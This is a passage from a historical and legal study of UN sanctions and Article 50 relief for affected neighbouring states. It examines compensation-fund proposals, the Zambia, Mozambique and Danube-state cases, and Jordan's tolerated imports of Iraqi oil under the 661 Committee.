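The objection from duty is correct about Article 50 but leaves out Article 49, which obliges the other members to assist. A government that insists on its neighbour's duty to comply can hardly treat its own duty to assist as optional. In 1962 the Court also saw no contradiction between a duty to carry out measures and a decision to help an overburdened state. These points show that the UN may pay, but they give no state a right to payment, so supporters of a fund still had to win a political decision.

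The Council would not have to raise the money before acting. It could impose sanctions at once and settle the bill later, as it does with peacekeeping, and a standing fund would already hold some money. The warning about paralysis is more serious as a prediction about votes. The permanent members would pay a large part of any compulsory fund, and some might use their veto to block sanctions or insist on weaker ones. A defender of the fund could answer that this would be an improvement, because governments should weigh costs that now fall on others. That answer is less persuasive when an aggressor's army has already crossed a border and the Council has days to respond.

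The claims over Iraq alone came to ten times the roughly $3 billion that UN peacekeeping cost in 1993, so a fund could have paid only a fraction of the total unless assessors cut the claims severely. Existing reserves and savings from reorganising the Secretariat could not plausibly have covered sums of that size, though some supporters argued that they would make new contributions unnecessary. Redirecting aid from the target to its neighbours, as UN agencies suggested, would have raised little when the target was an oil exporter such as Iraq.

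Whether a fund would encourage cooperation depends on its rules. Under the supporters' plan, all UN members would be eligible on equal terms. A fund that compensates for losses rewards compliance to some extent, because a state that keeps trading with the target has no lost trade to claim for. But the assessor sees only recorded trade, so a government could stop official exports and claim for them while the same goods were smuggled across the border. To encourage enforcement as well as share costs, the fund would have needed border inspectors or a rule for suspending payments, and neither appears in the published summaries of the proposals.

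The lenders were content with the existing arrangements. The president of the World Bank wrote in April 1993 that experience had not shown a need for any new instrument. That was reasonable if the aim was to help a country get through a crisis, which loans can do. But loans have to be repaid, so a frontline state that borrows still bears most of the cost of the sanctions, only later.

The compulsory fund was never created. In September 1993 the General Assembly compromised by inviting the Council to consider voluntary funds, credit lines and help with exports, but it did not set up any of them. In his November report Boutros-Ghali noted the disagreement and proposed more modest changes, including a single joint appeal when many states applied, a group of donors to follow it up, and a fund that the Secretary-General might create in the largest cases. He also wanted the Council to deal with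 Article 50 when it imposed sanctions. The Council did this in 1994, when it tightened sanctions on Haiti and, in the same resolution, asked the sanctions committee to examine requests for help.

### Why the claims stopped

In July 2017 the United Nations reported that its economic department had received no official appeal from a third state since 2003. The Secretary-General said this was because all the sanctions then in force were targeted, and concluded that there was less need to find ways of helping third states.

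The timing fits this explanation. In May 2003, the Council lifted the trade ban on Iraq, the last of its comprehensive sanctions. A neighbour can keep trading while its banks freeze the accounts of a few dozen officials. The Libyan case also supports the explanation, since an air and arms embargo produced no formal claim even in 1992, when many states were invoking Article 50.

The Council also began to include limited relief in the sanctions themselves. When it freezes a person's assets, it normally allows payments due under contracts signed before that person was listed, so a supplier in a neighbouring country can still collect what it is owed. The government concerned notifies the sanctions committee ten working days before it authorises such a payment. The Council has sometimes also protected firms from lawsuits over contracts that the sanctions stopped them from performing. The committees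 counted only 17 notifications and requests for exemption from asset freezes in 2016.

Disappointment may also partly explain the lack of claims. A government that remembered 1991 had little reason to put its diplomats through months of hearings to get only a letter of appeal. The Council had also lost interest. Its working group on sanctions finished in 2006 without a recommendation that explicitly dealt with help for third states, and in 2017 the economic department had no request from the Council to examine any case. Whether the low demand for claims or the small benefit from them mattered more is unclear from the available record.

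Article 50 does not cover many of the heaviest sanctions imposed since then. Russia can veto any Council measure against itself, so the sanctions on it come from the United States, the European Union and their partners. Its neighbours have no right under the Charter to consult the Council about these sanctions.

### The UN debates of 2025 and 2026

The subject was still on the UN's agenda in February 2025, when several delegations argued in the Special Committee that sanctions should not harm third states. According to the United Nations (2025) account of the session, delegates again suggested that the Secretariat improve its ability to assess the unintended side effects of sanctions, which they said it had not sufficiently developed in the past. Yet the Secretary-General had assured members in 2017 that the relevant units had kept their capacity to monitor such problems and to evaluate Article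 50 appeals. The doubts are understandable, because there had been no appeals to evaluate for two decades.

Much of the discussion concerned sanctions outside the UN. Iran proposed guidelines on preventing and redressing the harm done by "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. Other delegations replied that such sanctions were legitimate and that the committee should not be discussing them. That debate is mainly about the rights of target states and has little bearing on compensation for their neighbours.

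The General Assembly's legal committee took up the same subjects in October and November 2025, repeated the request for better assessment and adopted its draft resolution without a vote. The Special Committee met again in February 2026, and the draft of its report had a separate heading for assistance to third states, according to the United Nations (2026) list of session documents. According to the United Nations page for the autumn 2026 session, the Special Committee adopted the report a year after ending a run of three sessions in which members could not agree on a report.

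A new claim was most likely to arise from the sanctions on Iran. In September 2025, European governments completed a procedure to restore the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The General Assembly's legal committee began its debate about three weeks later, and the UN summary mentions no Article 50 claim. This is weak evidence that no government made one, since a government would send a claim to the Security Council, not the committee.

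Few claims seem likely anyway. The restored measures deal mainly with nuclear and missile goods, arms and named persons, while American sanctions do the most to block Iran's oil exports. A state that agrees with Russia that the UN sanctions never returned has no measures to carry out, so it has no losses to claim. States that accept the sanctions could write to the Council, but in August 2026 it still had not agreed who should chair that year's sanctions committees.

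## Replacing closed routes: Zambia, Mozambique and the Danube states

Donors can help a sanctioned state's neighbour without paying for its lost trade, by equipping another route for its goods or sending people to help police its border. Aid in kind is easier to check than a claim for lost income, because an engineer can work out how many lorries a detour needs. The UN first tried such aid on a large scale in Zambia.

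### Zambia: paying for a detour

Zambia has no coast, and its main railway to the sea ran south through Southern Rhodesia. After the minority government there declared independence in 1965, Zambia looked for new suppliers but kept using the railway. In 1972 the southern route still carried about 900,000 of the 1.43 million tons that Zambia imported in a normal year, excluding pipeline imports.

On 9 January 1973 Southern Rhodesia closed its border with Zambia. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Special Mission Established Under Resolution 326 (1973)* (1973) records Zambia's complaint that the Rhodesians wanted to force it to stop supporting the movement against minority rule. Zambia's representative also announced that his country would abandon the southern route altogether, to leave no excuse for failing to apply the sanctions.

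On a strict reading, a loss that the target inflicts by closing a border is not a cost of applying sanctions. Zambia's losses became such a cost when it decided not to go back to the southern route. The Security Council did not try to separate the two kinds of loss. On 2 February it commended Zambia for cutting its remaining trade with Southern Rhodesia and sent four Council members and six UN experts to work out what the other routes would need.

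The experts needed a baseline for Zambia's traffic, but the country had not had an ordinary year for a decade because of the break-up of its federation with Southern Rhodesia, a drought and a disaster at a copper mine. They and Zambian officials agreed to define normal traffic as the amount that would let people keep their standard of living and the economy grow "as if the special situation had not arisen". In practice they took 1972 imports, subtracted some unusual maize shipments and arrived at 120,000 tons a month. Exports, mostly copper, weighed less, so any system that could carry the imports could also carry the exports.

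The experts' annex to the UN Security Council report estimates how much of this the other routes could take.

| Route | Imports a month (tons) |
|---|---|
| Road to the port of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania | 43,000 |
| Rail through Zaire and Angola to the port of Lobito | 23,000 |
| Road through Tanzania to the port of Mombasa in Kenya | 22,000 |
| Road to Malawi, then rail to two ports in Mozambique | 17,000 |
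| Total | 105,000 |
| Normal traffic | 120,000 |

The experts thought that extra traffic through Malawi, better port operations and some air freight might close the gap. They called their figures largely theoretical and expected the new system to take about six months to reach them. Until then, Zambia would need an airlift for critical supplies.

They also checked Zambia's list of needs. Zambia had asked for 1,200 heavy vehicles, and they calculated that the Tanzanian and Kenyan routes needed about 1,250 more lorries, at a cost of 25 million kwacha, or $40 million. Zambia had asked for 200 railway wagons, and they recommended 300. The government had not inflated its claim in at least these two cases. Zambia's early estimate for the whole detour was 83 to 87 million kwacha, or $134 million to $140 million, excluding air freight.

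In Resolution 329, adopted on 10 March 1973, the Council appealed to all states for immediate help for Zambia. The border had been closed for two months, about as long as Jordan waited in 1990, but the appeal for Zambia came with a priced list of equipment.

The Secretary-General named Sir Robert Jackson, a senior UN official, as coordinator, and donors met every year from November 1973. At the first meeting, Jackson reported a good response, with the capital costs for 1973 fully covered. He was much less satisfied by July 1975, when he addressed the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that reviewed the programme. The record of that meeting, United Nations (1975), gives his estimate of the cost to the end of 1975.

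| Item | Cost to Zambia, 1973–75 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, buildings and other capital | $64 million |
| Running costs, including interest on extra borrowing | $250 million |
| Total | $315 million |
| Contributions from other states | $68.5 million |

Donors had covered about 22 per cent of the total, which was slightly more than the capital costs but far less than the running costs. This is what one would expect from relief in kind, although not all of the money went on equipment. A government can give a locomotive once and have something to show for it, but Zambia had to pay for fuel, drivers and longer journeys every month. Kenya's delegate complained that nobody had made a new pledge since June 1974.

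Some of the aid that donors described at that meeting was clearly meant for the detour. Denmark had spent about $1.7 million on lorry repair shops and on training drivers and mechanics, and Norway had given $2 million in cash. West Germany's programme looks more like ordinary development aid, since it consisted mostly of loans on easy terms, largely for farming and rural development.

Jackson's total also includes costs that sanctions alone did not cause. It had risen by about 14 per cent in a year, which he attributed partly to higher energy prices and inflation. The detour made Zambia more exposed to the oil price, so the two causes are hard to separate. Zambia also faced a much bigger loss, unrelated to the border, when copper fell from over $3,300 a ton to just over $1,200 in a year. At Zambia's 1972 export volume, that fall would cost about $1.5 billion over a full year, nearly five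 times the estimated cost of the closed border over three years. Jackson argued that Zambia should not have to wait its turn for help alongside other countries in economic trouble, because it was asking other members to share the cost of a policy they had pledged to support.

Less than a year later, Zambia gave very different figures. Its delegate told the Economic and Social Council in May 1976 that sanctions had cost nearly $500 million and that Zambia had received about $22 million. The higher cost may be counted from 1965, and the lower receipts may exclude loans or money spent on ports and roads in other countries, but he did not explain the calculation.

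Neither count seems to include the most valuable replacement route, the TAZARA railway from Zambia to Dar es Salaam. China financed it with an interest-free loan of several hundred million dollars, and construction began in 1970, before the border closed. Workers finished laying track in June 1975, and the line was due for completion two years ahead of schedule. In July Jackson reported that the combined routes could handle all of Zambia's trade.

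The detour moved some of the cost to other countries. Jackson said that some of Zambia's neighbours were suffering financially because they now carried its goods, and Zambia asked donors to help those neighbours too. The experts had warned in 1973 that overloaded lorries might break up the Great North Road through Tanzania. Compensating one frontline state can therefore lead to claims from the neighbours that carry its goods.

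It also left Zambia dependent on events in those countries. Civil war closed the railway through Angola in August 1975, a month after Jackson spoke, and the port at Dar es Salaam was often congested. In October 1978 President Kenneth Kaunda reopened the southern railway, which Zambia had done without for more than five years, chiefly to bring in fertiliser.

### Mozambique: when the neighbour is the route

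Southern Rhodesia reached the sea through Mozambique's railways and ports, so closing them deprived Mozambique of revenue but not of its own access to the sea. Services to neighbouring countries earned about $100 million a year, a quarter of Mozambique's foreign exchange, and $40 million of that came from Rhodesian traffic. Some 80,000 Mozambicans also worked in Southern Rhodesia and supported families at home.

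Mozambique became independent from Portugal in June 1975. A few weeks earlier, the heads of government of the Commonwealth, an association of Britain and mostly former British territories, had approved financial help for it to apply sanctions, a side payment offered in advance. President Samora Machel announced the closure of the border with Rhodesia on 3 March 1976, and his government invoked Article 50 a week later. On 17 March the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 386* (1976), which appealed to all states for immediate assistance and asked the Secretary-General to organise it.

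A UN mission led by Assistant Secretary-General A. A. Farah reported at the end of April. According to the United Nations (1976) record of the debate that followed, the mission found that Mozambique's direct losses would be between $110 million and $135 million a year. Mozambique would also have to spend $39 million a year on emergency projects in power, water, telecommunications and food production, to replace what Southern Rhodesia had supplied. Bangladesh's delegate cited slightly different figures from the same report, up to $156 million in the first year and $132 million a year after that.

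Farah's list included needs that Mozambique would have had even if it had never closed the border. Portuguese managers and technicians had left at independence, and a few ministries and agencies alone lacked more than 650 professionals. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister did not want donors to separate these needs from those the closure had caused. He asked for grants that they would not treat as "compensation for identifiable losses", and for investment that would end the country's dependence on its neighbours. In his view, restoring what sanctions had taken away would have restored an economy that Portugal had built for other people's benefit.

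The first offers of aid to Mozambique were modest. Britain promised £15 million over several years, about $27 million at the time, including an immediate loan of £5 million on easy terms. The Netherlands offered a loan of $4 million, which it said was on top of its normal programme. Zambia, itself short of money, sent 100,000 bags of maize, along with doctors and nurses. The British and Dutch pledges together came to less than a third of the direct losses Farah expected in a single year. Other governments promised to follow, but between 1976 and 1979 the Economic and Social Council repeatedly expressed concern that aid fell short of what Mozambique needed.

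The Security Council's 1977 appeal for Mozambique covered both the cost of sanctions and the damage done by Rhodesian attacks. The United Nations survey of 1993 separates the two. It treats help with defences as outside Article 50 and attributes the "economic loss and destruction of property" named in the appeal to military raids. This separation seems right, because Rhodesian forces claimed to be pursuing guerrillas, who could have drawn raids into Mozambique even if its trade had continued. Zambia also reported Rhodesian incursions and landmines while most of its imports were still crossing Southern Rhodesia.

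The distinction is less useful to a government that has to rebuild a bridge, and donors did not always follow it. The General Assembly still cited the 1976 resolution in its appeals for Mozambique after the sanctions ended in December 1979. Two months after they ended, a United Nations mission was in Zambia to plan further aid under a resolution on reconstruction and returning refugees.

Mozambique kept its border with Southern Rhodesia closed until the sanctions ended, and bore most of the cost of the closure. This did not isolate Southern Rhodesia, because South Africa openly refused to apply the sanctions and continued trading with it.

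### The Danube states: help with the policing

The 1992 sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro disrupted a busy transport corridor. The main roads and railways between the southern Balkans and central Europe crossed Serbia, and barges between central Europe and the Black Sea had to use its stretch of the Danube. The Council first banned trade with the two republics. Because cargoes supposedly crossing Serbia were being sold there, it also restricted the transit of fuel, steel and other strategic goods in November 1992, and most other transit in April 1993. Neighbouring countries therefore lost the route even for trade that had nothing to do with Serbia.

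The sanctions on Yugoslavia hurt states in the region in different ways. The 1993 survey lists their claims but gives no total. Ukraine's Danube shipping company lost freight income, and Ukraine also included a fall in tourism among its losses. Bulgaria and Romania had to reroute freight and pay for delays and extra monitoring, and Romania also lost income from joint ventures with Yugoslav firms. Hungary lost trade with a neighbouring market, and landlocked Macedonia lost its usual route north.

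Some governments put their losses in the billions of dollars. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of provisions of the Charter related to assistance to third States* (1997), the International Monetary Fund reviewed their estimates and, like Boutros-Ghali, wanted only the extra costs counted. The World Bank doubted that one method could fit every neighbour, because each had adapted to the sanctions differently. There is no agreed total, so the share of the losses that donors covered is unknown.

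Donors built no replacement route in time to help. Outside governments instead offered assistance with enforcement. Bulgaria and Romania had only one bridge across their Danube border until a second opened in 2013.

The neighbours could not shut their borders, as Mozambique had done, because food, medicine and authorised transit still had to cross. Customs officers had to tell these apart from a cargo of fuel with false papers. In October 1992 the European Community and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum for dialogue between East and West, began to send Sanctions Assistance Missions. These teams of foreign customs officers, mainly from western Europe and North America, worked beside the local ones. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania received the first teams, and Albania, Croatia, Macedonia and Ukraine followed later.

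If a lorry reached the Hungarian border with papers naming a buyer in Macedonia, on the far side of Serbia, the foreign officers had no power to stop it. They could send its details to a communications centre in Brussels, which asked the exporting country or the sanctions committee in New York whether the papers were genuine. Hungarian customs then decided whether to let the lorry through. From 1993 the Western European Union, a defence organisation, also sent patrol boats and police to help Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria control traffic on the Danube.

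This gave customs officers help that money and lorries could not. They could now check suspect documents against foreign registries, and foreign colleagues watched for dishonest officers. Large cargoes became much harder to move by river and rail. In 1996 officials who had run the sanctions met in Copenhagen and judged the system a success that had helped to bring Serbia to the peace talks of 1995. They were assessing their own work, but few observers dispute that enforcement was much tighter than it had been against Southern Rhodesia.

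Smuggling continued all the same, especially of fuel. Large quantities reached Serbia through Albania, Macedonia, Romania and Bulgaria, sometimes with the help of local officials. Macedonia had the least choice, because Greece closed their shared border in February 1994 in a dispute over Macedonia's name. This cut Macedonia off from the port of Thessaloniki, its main outlet to the sea and the route that would have made compliance affordable. Greece did this even though it belonged to the European Union, which was paying for the monitors.

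The missions did not make up for lost trade, and the money that followed was mostly loans. All eight states that sought help under Article 50 drew on International Monetary Fund lending between 1992 and 1996. Some of it came from a temporary facility for countries moving away from planned economies, which they could have used even if there had been no sanctions on Yugoslavia. In autumn 1993 nine states asked the General Assembly to take up economic assistance as a separate item. Croatia, the Czech Republic and Moldova were among them, although they had made no claim under Article 50.

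### The three cases compared

| | Zambia, 1973–78 | Mozambique, 1976–79 | Danube states, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main relief | Vehicles, transport works and a new railway | Loans, grants, food and technical staff | Foreign customs officers, river patrols and loans |
| Who paid | A small number of donors; China lent the money for the railway | Britain, the Netherlands and other donors | Western governments for the monitors; the borrowers themselves, in the end, for the loans |
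| Share of loss covered | About 22 per cent by 1975, without the railway | Early British and Dutch pledges were under a third of one year's direct loss | Unknown, because there is no agreed total |
| Whether the border held | Until October 1978, when the railway reopened | Until the sanctions ended | For most large cargoes, but much fuel got through |

Zambia's relief is the best documented, yet Zambia formally went back to its old route, while Mozambique held out despite being promised far less than it expected to lose. This is not evidence that relief weakens enforcement, because the two governments faced different choices. Zambia reopened a railway that it needed for its own supplies, since its other routes could not carry enough fertiliser in 1978. A landlocked state can face such a shortage however firmly its government supports the sanctions. Mozambique's railways had carried Rhodesian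 goods, so reopening them would have brought in money but would not have relieved a comparable shortage.

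## Jordan's permitted purchases of Iraqi oil

Jordan depended on Iraqi oil much as Zambia had depended on its southern railway. Iraq had supplied the oil under trade protocols since at least 1983, according to the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that investigated Iraq's banned weapons and government finances after the 2003 invasion. By 1990 Jordan was importing about 55,000 to 60,000 barrels a day. It kept buying Iraqi oil for most of the next thirteen years, despite a UN ban on such trade, because no member of the 661 Committee tried to stop it. The purchases gave Jordan relief at no cost to donors, but they also earned money for Iraq.

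### Jordan asks for relief

The most detailed account of the case is in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of the UN-appointed Independent Inquiry Committee led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. On 20 August 1990 Jordan's foreign minister asked the Security Council for relief under Article 50. He put the direct loss at no less than $1.5 billion a year and warned of the "total collapse" of the economy. This annual figure included a one-time debt of $310 million that Iraq already owed Jordan. Jordan had also guaranteed $2.6 billion that Iraq owed to a creditor the minister did not name.

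After the Saudi deliveries stopped in September, Jordan again depended entirely on Iraq for its oil. In a memorandum sent with Ripert's report in October, the Jordanian government said that it would keep importing Iraqi oil until it had an alternative. It would send Iraq no money and would instead subtract the value of the oil from Iraq's debt to Jordan. The proposal was reasonable because the embargo was meant to deprive Iraq of income, and oil delivered to repay an old debt would give Iraq no new money to spend.

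The Council neither approved nor rejected the proposal. In January 1991 British and American delegates suggested monitoring the border between Iraq and Jordan, and Jordan said it would welcome further UN visits, but nobody seems to have set up a monitoring system. Later that month American aircraft bombed five tanker lorries carrying Iraqi oil to Jordan. Jordan's foreign minister protested that his country was authorised to import the oil. The US State Department called the imports "a clear violation" of the embargo and said that the 661 Committee had never approved an exception.

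The war interrupted the deliveries only briefly. *Jordan Resumes Crude Oil Imports from Iraq* (1991), in the oil-industry weekly MEES, cites a Jordanian official who said on 23 April that 75 lorries a day were bringing in about 22,000 barrels. Before the war, 200 lorries a day had carried 60,000 barrels. The 661 Committee had still not decided anything about Jordan's oil.

### What the 661 Committee decided

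In mid-May 1991 the Jordanian government told the committee that it had great difficulty finding a secure supply elsewhere and intended to keep importing from Iraq. It repeated that it would pay by reducing Iraq's debt, and offered to report the quantity, value and dates of its imports every month.

The committee discussed this at a closed meeting on 21 May, officially recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional summary record of the 41st meeting* (1991). The chair proposed that the committee "take note" of the resumed imports because of Jordan's unique position, pending any arrangements to obtain oil from other sources. No member objected or commented, and nobody explained what taking note meant. The chair wrote to Jordan the next day without mentioning the debt or the monthly reports, but suggested that Jordan would keep looking for another supplier, which its government had not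 explicitly promised to do.

The press soon reported a simpler version. MEES's *Jordan's Crude Oil Imports from Iraq Rise to 55,000 b/d* (1991) reported a Jordanian energy official's statement that imports had returned to 55,000 barrels a day from 1 June, after the committee gave its approval. Later articles in other publications described the oil as "allowed" or as covered by special UN permission. Since the committee had met in private, reporters probably relied on what Jordanian officials told them.

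In taking note of the letter, the committee recorded only that it had received it. Approval would have given Jordan a legal exemption to cite whenever another government complained. Without one, the ban on Iraqi exports still applied to Jordan, so on a strict reading every delivery was a breach. Jordan did have some protection in practice, because the committee decided by consensus. A member that wanted to order Jordan to stop would have needed the agreement of all the others, including the United States.

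Jordan's reading had some support. The chair had attached the condition that the imports would continue only until Jordan found another source, which makes little sense unless the imports had been allowed. Later chairs repeated the condition in routine letters. In its *Note verbale dated 23 August 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Jordan* (United Nations, 1991), Jordan told the Secretary-General that it was complying with the sanctions. By then it had been buying Iraqi oil at the pre-war rate for nearly three months, so the government evidently saw no contradiction, or did not want to admit one.

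The evidence that Jordan had no valid exemption is stronger. An American law prohibited aid to countries that were not complying with the sanctions on Iraq, unless the president decided the aid was in the national interest. Successive presidents used this exception for Jordan every year from 1991 to 2002, and would not have needed it if Jordan had a valid exemption. The State Department acknowledged in a memorandum of December 1998 that Jordan was importing the oil despite the UN ban. Jordan also asked the Council more than once for official authorisation, which it would not have needed if it were already exempt.

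The United States and Britain preferred to leave the matter vague. A British official told the inquiry that everyone knew of the "Jordanian exception" and that others tolerated it because London and Washington wanted them to. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Iraq*, committee members thought that Jordan's economy depended on cheap Iraqi oil, and they wanted to keep Jordan's support for the other sanctions and for the Middle East peace process. A formal exemption might have encouraged other states with Article 50 claims to ask for one, though none of the officials the inquiry quotes gives this as the reason.

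Paul Conlon, who worked for the committee from 1990 to 1995, did not regard the legality of the imports as settled, and he raised the question in the trade press almost five years after the decision, in *How Legal Are Jordan's Oil Imports From Iraq?* (Conlon, 1996). The imports were closer to tolerated trade than to an exemption, although Jordan was the only buyer with a letter from the committee.

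### Incomplete reports and a disappearing debt

Jordan sent the committee 24 monthly reports between May 1991 and June 1994. At first many were missing, and the committee received reports for only six of the twelve months from August 1991 to July 1992. It usually took note of each report without discussion, and its records show no request for the missing ones.

In December 1993, Conlon compared the reports with the figures Jordan had sent to the UN's public trade database. The Independent Inquiry Committee later extended the comparison to 1994 and added the records of Iraq's state oil-marketing company.

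| Year | Jordan's reports to the 661 Committee | Jordan's figures in the UN trade database | Iraqi company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $135m | $269m | $334m |
| 1992 | $256m | $426m | $472m |
| 1993 | $249m | $438m | $405m |
| 1994 | $373m | $407m | $378m |

The missing months explain part of the gap in the first two years, but Conlon allowed for them and still found a large difference. In 1993, when the reports covered every month, they came to nearly $190 million less than the figure in the database. It isn't clear that Jordan was trying to hide anything, since a government that wanted to conceal its purchases would hardly have sent the larger figures to another UN office, where anyone could look them up.

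Conlon's second finding was more damaging because it concerned the debt that Jordan had given as its reason for buying the oil. He found three conflicting figures for the debt in Jordan's letters. On the reading he thought most reasonable, Iraq owed $238 million in mid-1991 and would have paid it off by April 1992. He concluded that the trade was earning currency for Iraq after that. He later told the inquiry that this calculation was "highly speculative".

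The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq's debt to Jordan rose by $1 billion between 1991 and 1995, because Iraq bought more Jordanian goods than its oil paid for. This is even harder to reconcile with Jordan's account. If the estimate is right, Iraq was spending the oil proceeds and borrowing more, not reducing its debt. In January 1994 Jordan's prime minister said openly that his country was paying for the oil with humanitarian goods.

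Conlon's memorandum reached the chair and the French, British and American delegates, but the committee's records show no discussion of it. Early in 1994, Jordan asked for compensation for all its direct and indirect losses. In May the American delegate asked the UN Secretariat for the total quantity and value of the oil, remarking that it could have made up many of those losses. The point was fair because a claim should allow for any relief the neighbour has already received, and Jordan's cheap oil was worth far more than most donors' grants.

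### How the protocols worked

Iraqi and Jordanian officials renegotiated the terms each year. From 1991 to 1993, according to officials the inquiry interviewed, Iraq gave Jordan 33,000 barrels a day free and charged about $16 a barrel for anything above that. If Jordan took 55,000 barrels a day, it paid an average of about $6.40 a barrel. From 1994 half the oil was free and the rest was discounted, on condition that Iraq's revenue stayed between roughly $200 million and $300 million a year.

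When the oil arrived, Jordan credited the agreed price to Iraq in an account at Jordan's own central bank. An Iraqi ministry that wanted goods such as soap or medicine ordered them from a Jordanian firm and gave the firm a voucher. The firm took the voucher to the central bank, which paid the firm and deducted the sum from Iraq's balance. In principle Iraq never received cash and could spend the money only with Jordanian suppliers, though some of them sold it goods from other countries.

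The arrangement made up for two of Jordan's losses by restoring the cheap oil and reopening part of the Iraqi market to Jordanian exporters. A cash grant to the government would have helped with the oil bill but would not have brought back customers for exporters such as soap factories.

Jordan and Iraq signed the protocol for 2001 in November 2000. Under its main terms, Jordan would export $450 million of goods to Iraq in 2001 and receive five million tons of oil, half of it free and the rest at a reduced price, according to an AFP report in Al Bawaba's *Jordanian parliament urges government to reject 'smart' sanctions on Iraq* (2001).

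The value of this subsidy depends on the oil price and the number of barrels in a ton. The Iraq Survey Group converts Iraqi crude at about 7.2 barrels per ton. The Congressional Research Service lists Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which averaged $19.24 a barrel from December 2000 to early July 2001 and $17.82 from then until the end of November. The volume-weighted average was $18.52.

| Step | Result |
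|---|---|
| 5 million tons at 7.2 barrels a ton | 36 million barrels |
| Market value at $18.52 a barrel | about $667 million |
| Subsidy, counting only the free half | about $333 million |
| Subsidy, counting all the oil less $450 million of goods | about $217 million |

The two subsidy figures ought to be closer. If Jordan supplied $450 million of goods for the half that was not free, it paid $25 a barrel, more than the market price. The figures probably differ partly because the price had fallen since the ministers signed. Iraqi oil averaged $25.50 a barrel in the second half of 2000, and at that price both methods give a subsidy of about $460 million. Jordan may also not have delivered all the goods, or the five million tons may have included refined products, which do not sell at the price of crude.

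Even the lowest figure is large compared with the aid Jordan was receiving. American aid, which required the yearly waivers, averaged roughly $120 million a year from 1991 to 2002. To replace the Iraqi oil, a donor would have had to offer about twice that every year and also find buyers for Jordan's exports.

The Iraq Survey Group's *Translations of Iraq's Bilateral Trade Protocols* includes the oil agreements that Jordan and Iraq signed for 2003. They provided for about 4 million tons of crude and nearly 900,000 tons of fuel oil, gas oil and liquefied gas. Iraq's free oil had become a $300 million grant from President Saddam Hussein "to the people of Jordan". Iraq would deduct the grant from the bill at $25 million a month. If the value of the oil fell far enough, the grant would shrink, but to no less than $200 million.

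Jordan would pay the European price of Iraq's Basra crude less 95 cents a barrel, a discount the parties could revise if freight rates changed. When the European price was above $20, Jordan would get back 40 per cent of the excess. At $27.70, the average for Iraqi oil in the winter before the war, the excess was $7.70 and the rebate $3.08, so Jordan would have paid $23.67. Over a full year the rebate and the grant together would have been worth about $390 million. The formula protected Jordan against a rise in the oil price, which its government had feared in 1990.

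### What Iraq earned

Other forms of relief transfer money from donors to the neighbour, but Jordan's oil purchases also gave money to Iraq, the target of the sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq raised $10.9 billion by illicit means between 1990 and 2003. The inquiry's later estimate, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, was $12.8 billion.

| Source of income | Iraq Survey Group | Independent Inquiry Committee |
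|---|---|---|
| Protocol with Jordan | $4.4bn | $6.0bn |
| Protocol with Syria | $2.8bn | $3.1bn |
| Protocol with Turkey | $710m | $807m |
| Protocol with Egypt | $33m | $45m |
| Sales to private buyers | about $1.2bn (by subtraction) | $1.0bn |
| Surcharges and kickbacks on UN-approved trade | $1.7bn | $1.8bn |
| Total | $10.9bn | $12.8bn |

Both investigations classed all the Jordanian sales as illicit, although the Iraq Survey Group also wrote that the 661 Committee had "neither approved nor condemned" them. On either estimate, Jordan was Iraq's largest source of illicit income, and it accounted for about 40 per cent of the lower total. If the committee's letter had amounted to an exemption, the Iraq Survey Group's total for illicit income would have been about $6.5 billion.

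The two estimates for Jordan differ by $1.6 billion. The Iraq Survey Group lacked complete Iraqi data and based its figure on announced protocol levels, invoices and estimates of Iraq's debt. The inquiry used the Iraqi oil company's record of what it had supplied, so its figure for the value of the oil is probably more reliable. Iraqi officials also told the inquiry that Iraq had imported $451 million of Jordanian goods in return, which cannot be right for the whole period. That figure almost matches the amount agreed for 2001, so it may be a single year's total.

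The money mattered most before December 1996, when Iraq began to sell oil legally under the UN's oil-for-food programme and spend the proceeds on approved goods. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq earned about $400 million a year from Jordan from 1991 to 1995, and concluded that the protocol had "ensured the Regime's financial survival" until the programme started. That conclusion may be too strong, since the sum was only about 4 per cent of Iraq's national output in 1996. But the embargo had made foreign currency scarce, and Iraq had few other ways to pay for imports.

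The arrangement tied Iraq's money to Jordanian suppliers, but this would have been a better safeguard if anyone had inspected the goods. In 1994 Jordan hired the British firm Lloyd's Register to inspect cargo at Aqaba, mainly so that foreign navies would stop intercepting ships on their way there. Its inspectors worked at the port and did not check Jordanian goods leaving for Iraq by road. Jordan ended the inspections in October 2000.

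By 2002 even the rule against cash payments no longer held. Iraqi officials had opened an account at the Jordan National Bank, a commercial bank, and 40 per cent of the price of some oil was now payable in cash. The Jordanian authorities paid in only about €5 million between September 2002 and January 2003. Nobody told the 661 Committee, although Jordan had promised in 1990 that no funds would go to Iraq.

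### Iraq's hold over Jordan

Under the protocols, Iraq could suspend Jordan's oil if Jordan enforced the sanctions too well, whereas a donor can suspend aid to a neighbour that stops enforcing them. Because Iraq and Jordan set new terms each year, Iraq could withhold the oil without breaking an agreement.

In 2001 Iraqi officials repeatedly warned Jordan and Turkey that their oil and trade would stop if they cooperated with the "smart sanctions" that Britain and the United States were proposing. The plan would have lifted most restrictions on civilian imports to Iraq, tightened the ban on arms, and put Iraq's oil trade with its neighbours under UN control so that the money no longer went to Baghdad. At the end of May, the speaker of Iraq's parliament urged Jordanian members of parliament to put pressure on their government. Eleven days later Jordan's lower house called on the government to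 reject the plan, which it described as harmful to the region's economies and Jordan's in particular. Jordan's prime minister also criticised the plan.

Jordan's politicians had other reasons to oppose the plan, including widespread sympathy for Iraqis living under the embargo, so the threat may have changed few minds. But Jordan would have lost its cheap oil under the proposal even without the threat. The oil arrangement had helped Jordan to live with the sanctions in 1991, and ten years later it gave Jordan a reason to resist improving them. When the Council adopted parts of the plan in May 2002, it left out the border controls, largely because Iraq's neighbours opposed them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

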